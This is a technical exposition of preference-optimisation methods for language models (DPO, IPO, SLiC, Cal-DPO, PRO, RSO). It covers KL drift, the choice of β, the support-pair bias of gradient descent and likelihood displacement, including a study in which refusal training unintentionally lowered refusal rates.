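All of these examples measure drift on answers in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence measures it on answers sampled from the policy. This difference changes which policies count as close to the reference model.

Let ℓ(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ℓ over the policy's own answers and ρ is the difference between ℓ for the preferred answer and ℓ for the rejected one. The gradient of the KL divergence is the average of ℓ(y)·∇log π(y) over answers from the policy. (The product rule gives a second term, the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero because probabilities always sum to one.)

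Now take two independent answers from the policy, hold them fixed, and differentiate ρ². The result is

2·[ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)]·[∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)].

Cross terms such as ℓ(y₁)·∇log π(y₂) average to zero because the draws are independent. The other two terms each contribute twice the KL gradient, so the gradient of ¼ρ² equals the KL gradient on average. Tang and colleagues, who point out this identity, write ½ρ² instead of ¼ρ², but the missing factor of two doesn't affect their argument. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives a version for single answers. Differentiating ½ℓ(y)² on the policy's own samples gives an unbiased estimate of the KL gradient, even though ½ℓ(y)² is a biased estimate of the KL divergence itself.

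The identity fails on a fixed dataset, because μ then determines how much each answer counts. In the earlier example where raters compared only A and B, one trained policy mostly wrote A and the other nearly always wrote C, an unrated answer. Both have ρ = 1.39 on the only pair in the data, so every offline loss penalises them equally, but the first policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.16 and the second's is 1.95.

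*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy trained with DPO can have nearly correct implied rewards and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference model. In its counterexample, the reference model gives zero probability to the third of three answers, and the trained policy makes the first two slightly less likely than the optimal policy does. The implied rewards for those two answers are nearly correct, but the remaining probability goes to the third answer, which makes the divergence infinite. The paper proves a similar result for IPO, so a finite target for ρ doesn't prevent this. Language models give every text some probability, so the divergence is finite in practice, though it can be very large. In RLHF with rewards between −R and R, the optimal policy's divergence can't exceed 2R/β, because the penalty would then outweigh any possible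 gain in reward.

When the training answers come from the policy itself, the IPO loss penalises the true KL divergence from the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* applies the loss to pairs that the current policy generates and a preference model ranks. The expected update then has the same direction as the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself minus τ times this divergence.

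In Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), Song and colleagues compute the DPO loss on offline pairs and add a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summarisation for one pass over the data, with three random seeds.

| Model size | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 69.0 | 49.0 |

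HyPO's summaries also won more often in comparisons judged by GPT-4. But an extra penalty should reduce drift, and DPO with a larger β might also have stayed closer to the reference model. The table alone therefore can't show that the fresh answers were essential.

### How closely the two penalties move together

Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which lowering the ρ² penalty doesn't lower the KL divergence. The reference distribution is a mixture of three Gaussian bumps centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the policy is the same mixture shifted by c. The data come from three narrower bumps at random locations. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, where the policy equals the reference. But between c = −1 and c = 1, the ρ² penalty has several other local minima, some far from c = 0. Gradient descent on that penalty could get stuck in one of them and never return to the reference.

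Such examples are easy to find, and Tang and colleagues needed at most five random attempts. But the example leaves out the preference term. Offline training also starts at c = 0, and the two penalties rise and fall together near that point, so a policy would have to drift away before it could get stuck.

They then used the squared loss to train a 700-million-parameter T5 model on human comparisons of summaries, and measured the ρ² penalty and the KL divergence during training. With a large β, the penalty stayed small and the KL divergence followed it closely. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and the relationship became hard to see. Results were similar for the other five losses, though KL varied slightly more with the logistic loss.

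Where ½ρ² and the KL divergence were well correlated, ½ρ² ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. The KL divergence was therefore about ten times as large, but both varied by a factor of about 100. Tang and colleagues instead interpret these ranges as an order of magnitude more variation in the KL divergence, which they consider a possible source of instability.

The KL divergence was about ten times the average of ½ρ². If the pairs had come from the policy, it would have been about half that average for small drifts. The actual value was about twenty times higher than that, which suggests that the policy had moved much further on the answers it was writing than on those in the dataset.

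### Uncertain preferences and a different β

Tang and colleagues respond to criticism of DPO by arguing that real preferences are almost never certain, so losses that keep widening the margin between preferred and rejected responses behave reasonably in practice. They also argue that raising β can compensate for these losses' weaker built-in limit on drift from the reference model.

According to *ROPO* (2024), many studies have found noise in 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels, whether people or language models supplied them. Disagreement among raters helps limit drift from the reference model only if it enters the loss. When each pair has a single label, a policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately is trained as if every preference were certain, even though some labels are wrong.

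Whether the scores stay finite therefore depends on how similarly the network scores similar pairs. Suppose 100 pairs offer nearly the same choice and 80 of the labels favour the same kind of answer. If the network gives all 100 pairs one shared score, the logistic loss has a finite optimum at z = 1.386, as it would for 100 labels on one pair. If the network memorises the pairs individually, every score can grow without limit. Long training makes memorisation more likely. When Song and colleagues trained for five passes over the data, DPO's KL divergence on held-out prompts grew more than HyPO's. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early limits this kind of overfitting.

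Raising β does not always reduce drift, because β also affects the speed of training. At ρ = 0 the slope of the DPO loss with respect to ρ is −β/2, so a very small β gives very small updates. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate with plain gradient descent. At β = 0.0005 the policy hardly moved. The KL divergence peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01.

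Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively ends when the slope falls below some threshold s. Solving βσ(−βρ) = s gives

ρ = (1/β)·log(β/s − 1).

The drift is zero at β = 2s, peaks near β = 4.6s, and then declines. The usual belief that a larger β means less drift therefore holds only above the peak. DPO's default of 0.1 is far above it in this experiment, so the finding matters mostly for very small values of β. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update, also hide much of the effect.

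The loss value does not help in choosing β, since it depends only on the product βρ. Kruzhilov compared two runs on the UltraFeedback dataset, one with β = 0.01 and one with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, the factor was about ten.

Papers scale the IPO loss differently. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the forms (βρ − 1)², τ(ρ − 1/(2τ))² and (ρ − 1/(2τ))² all have their minimum at ρ = 10, but their slopes at ρ = 0 are −0.2, −1 and −20. Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, the policy therefore initially moves 100 times faster with the third form than with the first.

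Kruzhilov corrects DPO by dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which makes the initial slope −1/2 for every β. In the threshold model, drift then falls steadily as β rises. The change doesn't move the minimum, which is still at infinity for a pair whose preference is certain.

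## Support vectors and falling probabilities during training

When a pair's preference is certain, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite ρ, so the weights keep growing throughout training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights approaches that of the hard-margin support vector machine solution, even though the logistic loss includes no margin and no penalty on the norm.

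### The limiting direction under a logistic loss

The theorem concerns linear classifiers without an offset, trained on data that some weight vector classifies perfectly. Let ŵ be the hard-margin solution, the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Gradient descent with a small enough fixed step then produces the weights

w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly,

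where t is the number of steps. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t.

The result follows from the exponential tail of the loss. Late in training every score z is large, and an example's weight in the gradient, σ(−z), is close to exp(−z). If one example has a score of 10 and another a score of 20, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. As the scores grow, these ratios widen until only the lowest-scoring examples contribute noticeably to the gradient. The model's weight vector then points along a positive combination of those examples. This is the optimality condition of the support vector machine, and those examples are its support vectors.

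Two pairs with input vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1) show how the three losses differ. The table gives the result of training from zero in very small steps, with a slope of γ = 1.

| Method | Final weights | Scores of the two pairs | Angle from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin support vector machine | (1, 0) | 1 and 2 | 0° |
| Logistic loss | grow without limit | grow without limit | approaches 0° |
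| Hinge loss | (1, 0.14) | 1 and 2.14 | 8° |
| Squared loss | (1, −1) | 1 and 1 | −45° |

The first pair is the only support vector. Under the logistic loss, the angle starts at 18°, falls to about 4° by the time the loss reaches 0.001, and is still about 2° when the loss reaches 0.000001.

Without a norm penalty, the hinge loss doesn't reach the support vector machine's solution. Training stops once both pairs clear the threshold, so the final direction depends on the path training took. The squared loss sets an exact target for each pair, so the easy second pair influences the result as much as the hard first one. With more parameters than pairs, gradient descent from zero on the squared loss finds the shortest vector that meets every target.

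Soudry and colleagues stress that the limit is specific to gradient descent. Adam leads to a different direction.

### Support pairs in DPO

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* applies this theorem to the linearised version of DPO, in which each pair's input vector is the gradient of its score at the starting weights. The change in the model's weights is then a weighted sum of these vectors, where each pair's coefficient is the total of its gradient weights, σ(−βρ), over training. The totals for easy pairs soon stop growing, while those for the hardest pairs keep growing, so only the hardest pairs, called "support pairs", determine the final direction of the change.

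The paper also bounds the number of support pairs. The bound is small when some direction separates all pairs by a wide margin and the input vectors do not all point the same way. For 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the bound is 14 support pairs in GPT-2 Small and 11 in GPT-2 Medium.

A second experiment measured the share of the total weight that belonged to the top 10 per cent of 1,000 pairs. If all pairs had equal weight, this share would be 10 per cent.

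| Model | Share after epoch 1 | Intermediate share | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

The GPT-2 results have the predicted form, although more than half the weight still lies outside the top tenth after 1,000 epochs.

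The results for the two larger models are hard to reconcile with the definition of the total. No gradient weight can exceed 1, and every pair starts at 0.5. If both epochs had the same number of steps, a running total could reach 42 per cent after the second epoch only if the average weight during the first was below 0.2. For these models, the table may therefore report the weights within each epoch rather than a running total. If so, it shows which pairs were still producing gradients late in training, but is weaker evidence of which pairs determined the overall direction.

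The paper also finds that the input vectors are sparse. In five models of up to 9 billion parameters, 91 to 95 per cent of the entries were near zero, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for the gradients used in supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the many tokens the two answers share, whose contributions cancel when one gradient is subtracted from the other. The hinge and squared losses use the same difference of gradients, so this kind of sparsity isn't specific to DPO. The DPO vectors also carry a factor of β, which shrinks every entry and would inflate the number counted as near zero under a fixed threshold.

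### How far this applies to ordinary training

DPO runs usually last one to three epochs. After one epoch, the top tenth of pairs held only 11 or 12 per cent of the weight in all four models, so the update was close to a plain average over the data. All the losses on ρ weight pairs equally at the first step, so a short run gives them little time to differ in which pairs they emphasise. The theorem describes what happens when training continues long after the model has ranked every pair correctly.

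The separability assumption is easy to meet. GPT-2 Small has 124 million weights, so some change to them will almost certainly rank 1,000 pairs correctly in the linearised model, whether or not the labels are right. However, a wrongly labelled pair conflicts with the rest of the data, so it is likely to have one of the lowest scores and become a support pair. If a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, as some estimates suggest, these errors may strongly influence the final direction.

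Linearisation is harder to justify, and the paper acknowledges that it may fail when large models are trained. Some evidence supports it for GPT-2. The bounds of 14 and 11 used the networks' actual weight changes, and could be computed only because the linear approximation, given those changes, still ranked all 100 pairs correctly. This supports the approximation as a guide to the order of the answers, but not to their probabilities.

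### When both probabilities fall

The log-probabilities from the run on 100 pairs with GPT-2 Medium show a side effect of this growth.

| Epoch | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Policy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The policy gap grew by 117, as the loss requires, but the log-probability of the preferred answers also fell by 61, making a typical preferred answer about 10²⁶ times less likely.

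Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training lowers the loss. The lost probability has to go to other answers. Displacement is benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Every loss on ρ permits the probabilities of both answers to fall, because adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves ρ unchanged. SLiC's hinge on the policy gap permits this for the same reason. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns, since a target for the difference does not determine either log-probability.

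That explains why both probabilities can fall, but not what causes them to fall. If each answer had its own adjustable logit, training on a single pair would raise the preferred answer's logit and lower the rejected one's, so the preferred answer's probability could only rise. In a language model the answers share weights, so a step that lowers one answer's probability can also lower that of a similar answer.

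### How similar answers fall together

Suppose a model's next token depends on one hidden number, h, and that raising h by 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, of "No" by −1 and of "Never" by −2. In the training data, "No" is the preferred response and "Never" the rejected one. Raising h by 1 widens the gap between their logits by 1, so training raises h. But this also raises the logit of "Yes" while lowering the other two.

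| Increase in h (equal to ρ) | "Yes" | "No" | "Never" | Odds of "No" over "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 126 |

The model learns the preference but ends up giving the opposite answer. How far this goes depends on the shape of the loss, and a finite target limits the displacement without preventing it. A squared loss with a target of ρ = 1 stops in the second row, as does a hinge loss with its threshold at the same value, while DPO continues until "Yes" has nearly all the probability.

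Real models have hidden vectors with thousands of dimensions, and training also changes each token's output vector, which converts the hidden vector into that token's logit. Razin and colleagues analyse this case under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the hidden vectors directly. For one-token answers, two things lower the preferred token's probability: similarity between its output vector and the rejected token's, and the presence of likely tokens whose output vectors point along the difference between the two. For example, if "No" is preferred to "Never", subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

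This was tested by training models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the probability of the preferred token at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
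| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Sure (respelt), Maybe, No, Never |

The third row shows a large but harmless displacement, because the probability moved to tokens that differ only in capitals or spacing. IPO produced similar results. With one prompt and one-token answers, neither conflicting examples nor answer length can explain the effect.

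For longer answers, Razin and colleagues propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden vectors along the preferred answer and H_l the sum along the rejected one. The score is

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score predicts more displacement. In one experiment, three models were each trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged answers, with the groups chosen at five levels of the score. In every model, displacement increased with the score, and the preferred answers in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. Neither the edit distance between the answers nor the similarity of their last hidden vectors predicted displacement.

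Part of this success may come from the length of the rejected answers. Nearly all inner products between hidden vectors are positive, so a longer rejected answer adds positive terms to H_w·H_l and raises the score. Pairs with high scores tended to have longer rejected answers.

### Training to refuse

Displacement matters most when the answers that gain probability are harmful. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt from chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the models with DPO. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 2B.

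In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the data mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", suppressing one refusal lowered the probability of the other. Training only on pairs with two harmful answers also caused a drop.

Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping more than 15 per cent of the pairs brought the drop back. Choosing pairs with clearly different answers was therefore more effective here than changing the loss.

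### Other explanations

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) attribute displacement to unequal gradients. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability is π(y_w)/π(y_l) times as large as the derivative with respect to the preferred answer's. This ratio grows as the rejected answer becomes rarer, and they conclude that training turns into suppressing rejected answers. They contrast this with reward models, whose two derivatives are always equal in size.

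The contrast depends on the choice of variable. With respect to log-probabilities, DPO's two derivatives are also equal and opposite, and both shrink as ρ grows. The ratio reflects only that a given absolute change is proportionally larger for a smaller probability. Their account also needs the two answers to share tokens and patterns, so it is close to Razin and colleagues' account. The difference between DPO and a reward model is better explained by how their outputs are used. Lowering both of a reward model's scores by the same amount doesn't change how it compares the answers, whereas lowering both probabilities makes a policy more likely to generate other answers.

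Yan and colleagues trained a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers. The preferred answers first gained probability and then lost it to answers that appeared in no pair. The effect was mildest when the network initially gave both answers in a pair a fairly high probability.

They found some support for this in Baichuan 2 models trained on mathematics. When the 13-billion-parameter model had written both answers itself, the share of its solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks rose from 32.2 to 37.1 per cent. When both answers came from elsewhere, it fell to 26.8 per cent. The 33-billion-parameter model improved in both cases, from 44.5 per cent to 47.5 per cent with its own answers and 46.6 per cent with answers from elsewhere.

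Asadi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the KL penalty. They change the RLHF objective so that the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, leaving the policy free to move probability to any other answer at no cost. Let λ be the highest reward among those other answers. At the optimum, moving a little probability between a dataset answer and that best alternative changes nothing, so

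r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β = λ.

A dataset answer whose reward is no higher than λ therefore ends with at most 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its reference probability. When two dataset answers are compared, the constants cancel, so the relation between ρ and the rewards is the same as in RLHF and gives the same DPO loss.

This proves that the DPO loss cannot distinguish the two objectives, but not that training moves towards the optimum of the modified objective, because the RLHF optimum also minimises the loss.

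Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, find the missing information inside the loss. For a single pair, with z = βρ,

log(1 + exp(−z)) = −z/2 + log(exp(z/2) + exp(−z/2)).

The first term rewards a larger gap. The second term is lowest at z = 0 and treats both answers alike, so it restrains movement in either direction without using the label. One could therefore compute the second term between any two answers, including unlabelled ones. Ordinary DPO computes it only between the two answers in a pair, which does not prevent both probabilities from falling together. Computing it over every pair of possible answers would also fix the absolute probabilities.

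### A fall is sometimes correct

A preferred answer need not become more likely at the KL-penalised optimum. An answer's log-ratio there is r/β − log Z, so its probability rises only if its reward is high relative to the rewards of the other answers the model might write.

Suppose that the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.1 each and a third answer 0.8, and that their rewards are 1, 0 and 3 respectively. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.017 and the third answer 0.98. The probabilities of both answers in the pair should fall because the reference model already gives a better answer high probability. This can easily happen when a weaker model wrote the dataset.

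A loss computed only on the pair cannot distinguish this case from harmful displacement. Terms that force up the preferred answer's probability add the assumption that this answer is good in absolute terms. That is often reasonable for mathematics, where the preferred answer may be a verified solution, but less so for a choice between two mediocre summaries.

### Terms that fix the level

SLiC's supervised term, −λ·log π(y_t), is an early example of such an assumption. If the target text y_t is the preferred answer, the term opposes displacement directly, and its slope stays at λ however likely the answer becomes. If the target is a separate human-written text, the term helps only as far as that text resembles the preferred answer. Later methods add the supervised loss to DPO or set explicit levels for both answers.

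Let ℓ_w and ℓ_l be the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of the preferred and rejected answers, so that ρ = ℓ_w − ℓ_l. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared terms to a logistic loss on ρ:

(ℓ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ℓ_l + 1/(2β))².

These give the preferred answer a positive target and the rejected answer a negative one. Asadi and colleagues' C2-DPO instead adds

λ(ℓ_w + ℓ_l)²,

which penalises the two answers for moving in the same direction. The two methods are closely related, because Cal-DPO's terms equal

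½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½(ℓ_w + ℓ_l)².

Cal-DPO's squared terms split into an IPO loss with a target of 1/β and C2-DPO's penalty. Cal-DPO is closer to IPO than to DPO. At β = 0.1, the squared terms start with a slope of −10 with respect to ℓ_w, compared with −0.5 for the logistic term.

Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, extends the restraint in their decomposition to unlabelled answers. There are too many of these to enumerate, so PRO groups them into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies the preferred answer's probability by the largest factor, the hyper response's by a smaller one, and the rejected answer's by the smallest. With one pair per prompt, the preferred answer must then gain probability, because the three probabilities sum to 1 and cannot all fall.

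For answers of realistic length, the hyper response has a probability of almost 1 under both models, so its log-ratio is almost 0. Comparing each labelled answer with it therefore amounts to penalising any movement of ℓ_w and ℓ_l away from 0. Despite its different derivation, PRO also limits the size of the individual log-ratios.

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) returns to a form close to SLiC's. Its loss has no reference model and combines a supervised term on the preferred answer with a hinge on the policy gap, multiplied by a sigmoid that weakens the hinge as the gap widens. A further term penalises very low probabilities for individual tokens in the rejected answer, on the grounds that rejected answers also contain correct grammar and sound reasoning.

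| Method | Constraint on absolute probabilities | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC | Pushes a target text up without limit | No |
| DPO with a supervised term | Pushes the preferred answer up without limit | Yes |
| Cal-DPO | Sets a target for each answer's log-ratio | Yes |
| C2-DPO | Keeps the sum of the two log-ratios near 0 | Yes |
| PRO | Compares both answers with all others combined | Yes |
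| SLIME | Pushes the preferred answer up and limits the fall of rejected tokens | No |

### Tests of the remedies

Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check for compliance). They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summarisation and on HH-RLHF dialogues, and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the starting model. CPO, one of the baselines, combines a preference loss with a supervised one.

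| Method | GSM8K | IFEval | Summarisation wins | Dialogue wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 3.2 | – | – |
| DPO | 21.8 | 10.5 | 71.2% | 69.3% |
| IPO | 27.1 | 11.5 | 72.2% | 63.2% |
| SLiC | 33.7 | 12.5 | 68.6% | 65.5% |
| CPO | 33.1 | 13.3 | 73.1% | 72.3% |
| DPO with a supervised term | – | – | 69.4% | 65.3% |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 21.7 | 75.6% | 73.5% |

DPO made the model worse at mathematics, as one would expect if it lowers the probability of correct solutions. Cal-DPO reversed this decline, and its preferred answers gained probability during training. But SLiC came within about a point of Cal-DPO on GSM8K. Xiao and colleagues write SLiC as the normalised hinge, without a supervised term. If their baseline followed that formula, training with a loss that has no absolute term recovered nearly as much accuracy as Cal-DPO did.

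Supervised terms gave mixed results. CPO, which includes one, beat DPO on both win rates, but DPO with a supervised term did worse than plain DPO on both. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that SLiC's supervised term hardly mattered for summarisation, where many summaries are acceptable and displacement may do little harm.

Guo and colleagues compared methods on a Mistral 7B model, using the best of several β values. PRO scored 20.2 on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, against 18.4 for DPO, and 29.0 on IFEval, against 19.2. They also used growth in answer length as a sign that probability was shifting to unintended answers. On HH-RLHF at β = 0.1, DPO's answers became much longer and their win rate fell, while PRO's stayed stable. Length is an imperfect indicator, because it also rose from 114 to 236 under KTO, which scores answers individually and should not have this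 weakness.

Asadi and colleagues report that, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, C2-DPO beat DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by a language model. Afanasyev and Iov report gains over DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench and the harder Arena-Hard, using Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. They ran each method with one set of hyperparameters and one random seed, so better tuning of the baselines could account for some of the difference.

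## Drawing training pairs by rejection sampling

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to obtain preference pairs. They want to estimate π*, the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective, and argue that a maximum likelihood estimate requires labelled pairs drawn from π* itself. DPO trains on the answers raters saw, which often come from a mixture of other models, and has no reward model to help it find better ones. SLiC samples its answers from the reference model. Liu and colleagues' method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), uses a reward model to select answers from the reference model that together resemble draws from π*.

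### From a ranker to a reward

RSO starts with a pairwise ranking model, an 11-billion-parameter T5 that Liu and colleagues fine-tune on human comparisons. Given a prompt and two answers marked A and B, the model outputs the letter of the better one. The probability of "A" estimates the share of raters who would prefer the first answer. Liu and colleagues flip the order of the answers at random so that the model can't learn to favour a position. The model agrees with raters on 73 per cent of held-out comparisons for summaries and 70 per cent for dialogue.

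Rejection sampling needs one number for each answer. Liu and colleagues therefore pick a baseline answer for the prompt, at random from the reference model's output, and give it a reward of zero. If p is the ranker's probability that y beats the baseline, the Bradley–Terry model implies that

r(x, y) = log(p/(1 − p)).

An answer with an 88 per cent chance of beating the baseline has a reward of 2, and one with a 27 per cent chance has a reward of −1.

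When the Bradley–Terry model holds, a different baseline shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same constant, which doesn't affect the sampler. When it doesn't hold, the baseline can change the order of the answers. For example, if raters prefer A to B and A to C 55 per cent of the time each, but B to C 99 per cent of the time, then with C as the baseline, A's reward is 0.2 and B's is 4.6. With A as the baseline, A's reward is 0 and B's is −0.2. Liu and colleagues note that one could in theory compute the rewards from all comparisons among a set of answers, but leave this to future work.

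### Accepting and rejecting answers

Rejection sampling is a general way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample, with the help of one that is easy to sample. The easy distribution here is the reference model, and the hard one is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Let r_max be the highest reward of any answer to the prompt. One draws a candidate from the reference model and keeps it with probability

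exp((r − r_max)/β).

The probability of drawing y and keeping it is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), so the kept answers follow the target distribution. The intractable sum Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO.

The earlier example with two answers confirms this. The reference model gave A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2, and their rewards were 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the sampler keeps every B and keeps A with probability exp(−2) = 0.135, so it draws and keeps A 10.8 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. Of the answers it keeps, 35 per cent are A and 65 per cent are B, which matches the optimal probabilities.

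The next table applies the rule to four answers that the reference model writes equally often. The last two columns give each answer's share of a long series of independent accepted draws.

| Reward | Acceptance, β = 0.5 | Acceptance, β = 5 | Share, β = 0.5 | Share, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 26% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 3.5% | 23% |
| −1 | 0.002 | 0.55 | 0.2% | 17% |

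The highest reward among all possible texts is unknown in practice, so Liu and colleagues draw 64 candidate answers for each prompt and use the highest reward among them as r_max. Their algorithm goes through the candidates and keeps each one with the probability above. It then removes the kept answers from the pool, recomputes r_max for the rest and repeats the process until it has eight answers. In the table, after the answer with reward 2 is removed, the acceptance probabilities of the others at β = 0.5 become 1, 0.14 and 0.007.

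The eight answers form four pairs, and the ranker labels each pair. The policy then trains on these pairs with a logistic or hinge loss, as it would on any other preference data.

### Best-of-N and plain sampling as limits

As β goes to infinity, every acceptance probability approaches 1, and RSO becomes plain sampling from the reference model. As β goes to zero, only the best remaining candidate passes in each round, so the algorithm keeps the k highest-scoring answers out of N. With k = 1, this is best-of-N selection. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama 2 and Anthropic's early assistant called this selection "rejection sampling", although it is deterministic given the candidates.

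They regard β as a measure of trust in the reward model. A small β suits an accurate reward model, but with an inaccurate one it selects answers that were mistakenly scored too high, and a policy trained on those answers learns to exploit the mistakes. In their experiments, β = 0.5 worked better than smaller or larger values.

The size of the pool limits how far best-of-N can move from π_ref, although they also say that it applies no regularisation. An answer y appears on average 64·π_ref(y|x) times among 64 candidates, so best-of-64 can make it at most 64 times as common as it is under π_ref. When the sampler keeps eight of the 64, an answer's share can grow by a factor of at most eight, whatever the value of β. The true π* has no such limit. At β = 0.5, a reward advantage of two points multiplies one answer's odds against another by 55.

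Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates goes to infinity, the algorithm yields distinct samples from the optimal policy for the estimated reward. In this limit, the expected acceptance rate is the average of exp((r − r_max)/β) over responses sampled from the reference model. In the table, this rate is 0.36 at β = 0.5 and 0.80 at β = 5.

With 64 candidates, the sampler departs from the theorem in three ways. An answer that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.6 per cent chance of entering the pool, however high its reward. Drawing without repeats also lowers the average reward of the kept answers. In the table at β = 0.5, two independent draws would both be the best answer about half the time. Drawing without repeats is still a sensible compromise, because a pair of identical answers would be useless for training. Liu and colleagues also sample candidates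 at a temperature of 0.7 and choose each token from only the 40 most likely, which favours likely text, so the candidates come from a sharpened version of the reference model.

### The sampler and the loss are separate choices

Liu and colleagues present RSO together with their unified view of DPO and SLiC, but the unification doesn't depend on the sampler. DPO and the normalised hinge loss are both classification losses on the same score, ρ, whatever pairs they are trained on. Nor does any step of the rejection sampler depend on the choice of loss. The paper's experiments combine three losses with three sources of pairs, giving nine methods, including DPO and a close relative of SLiC.

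Other papers also separate the loss from how the training pairs are produced. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, divide DPO variants into those that change the objective and those that change the sampler, and list RSO among the latter. *DCRM* (2025) classifies preference datasets without reference to the loss, by whether both answers come from the same source and whether a reward model labels each pair or the dataset's creators assume that the stronger model's answer is better. By these criteria, RSO's pairs have a single source and labels from a reward model.

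The sampler and the loss could have shared one parameter, because DPO's slope is the KL strength β and the sampler's target distribution contains the same β. But Liu and colleagues use β = 0.5 in the sampler and a slope of γ = 0.05 in the loss. For two answers whose rewards differ by 1, the sampler's target multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e² ≈ 7.4. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss with this slope is lowest when those odds have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The pairs therefore don't come from the policy that the loss estimates, even though the sampler was meant to draw them from that policy.

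### Maximum likelihood works with pairs from any source

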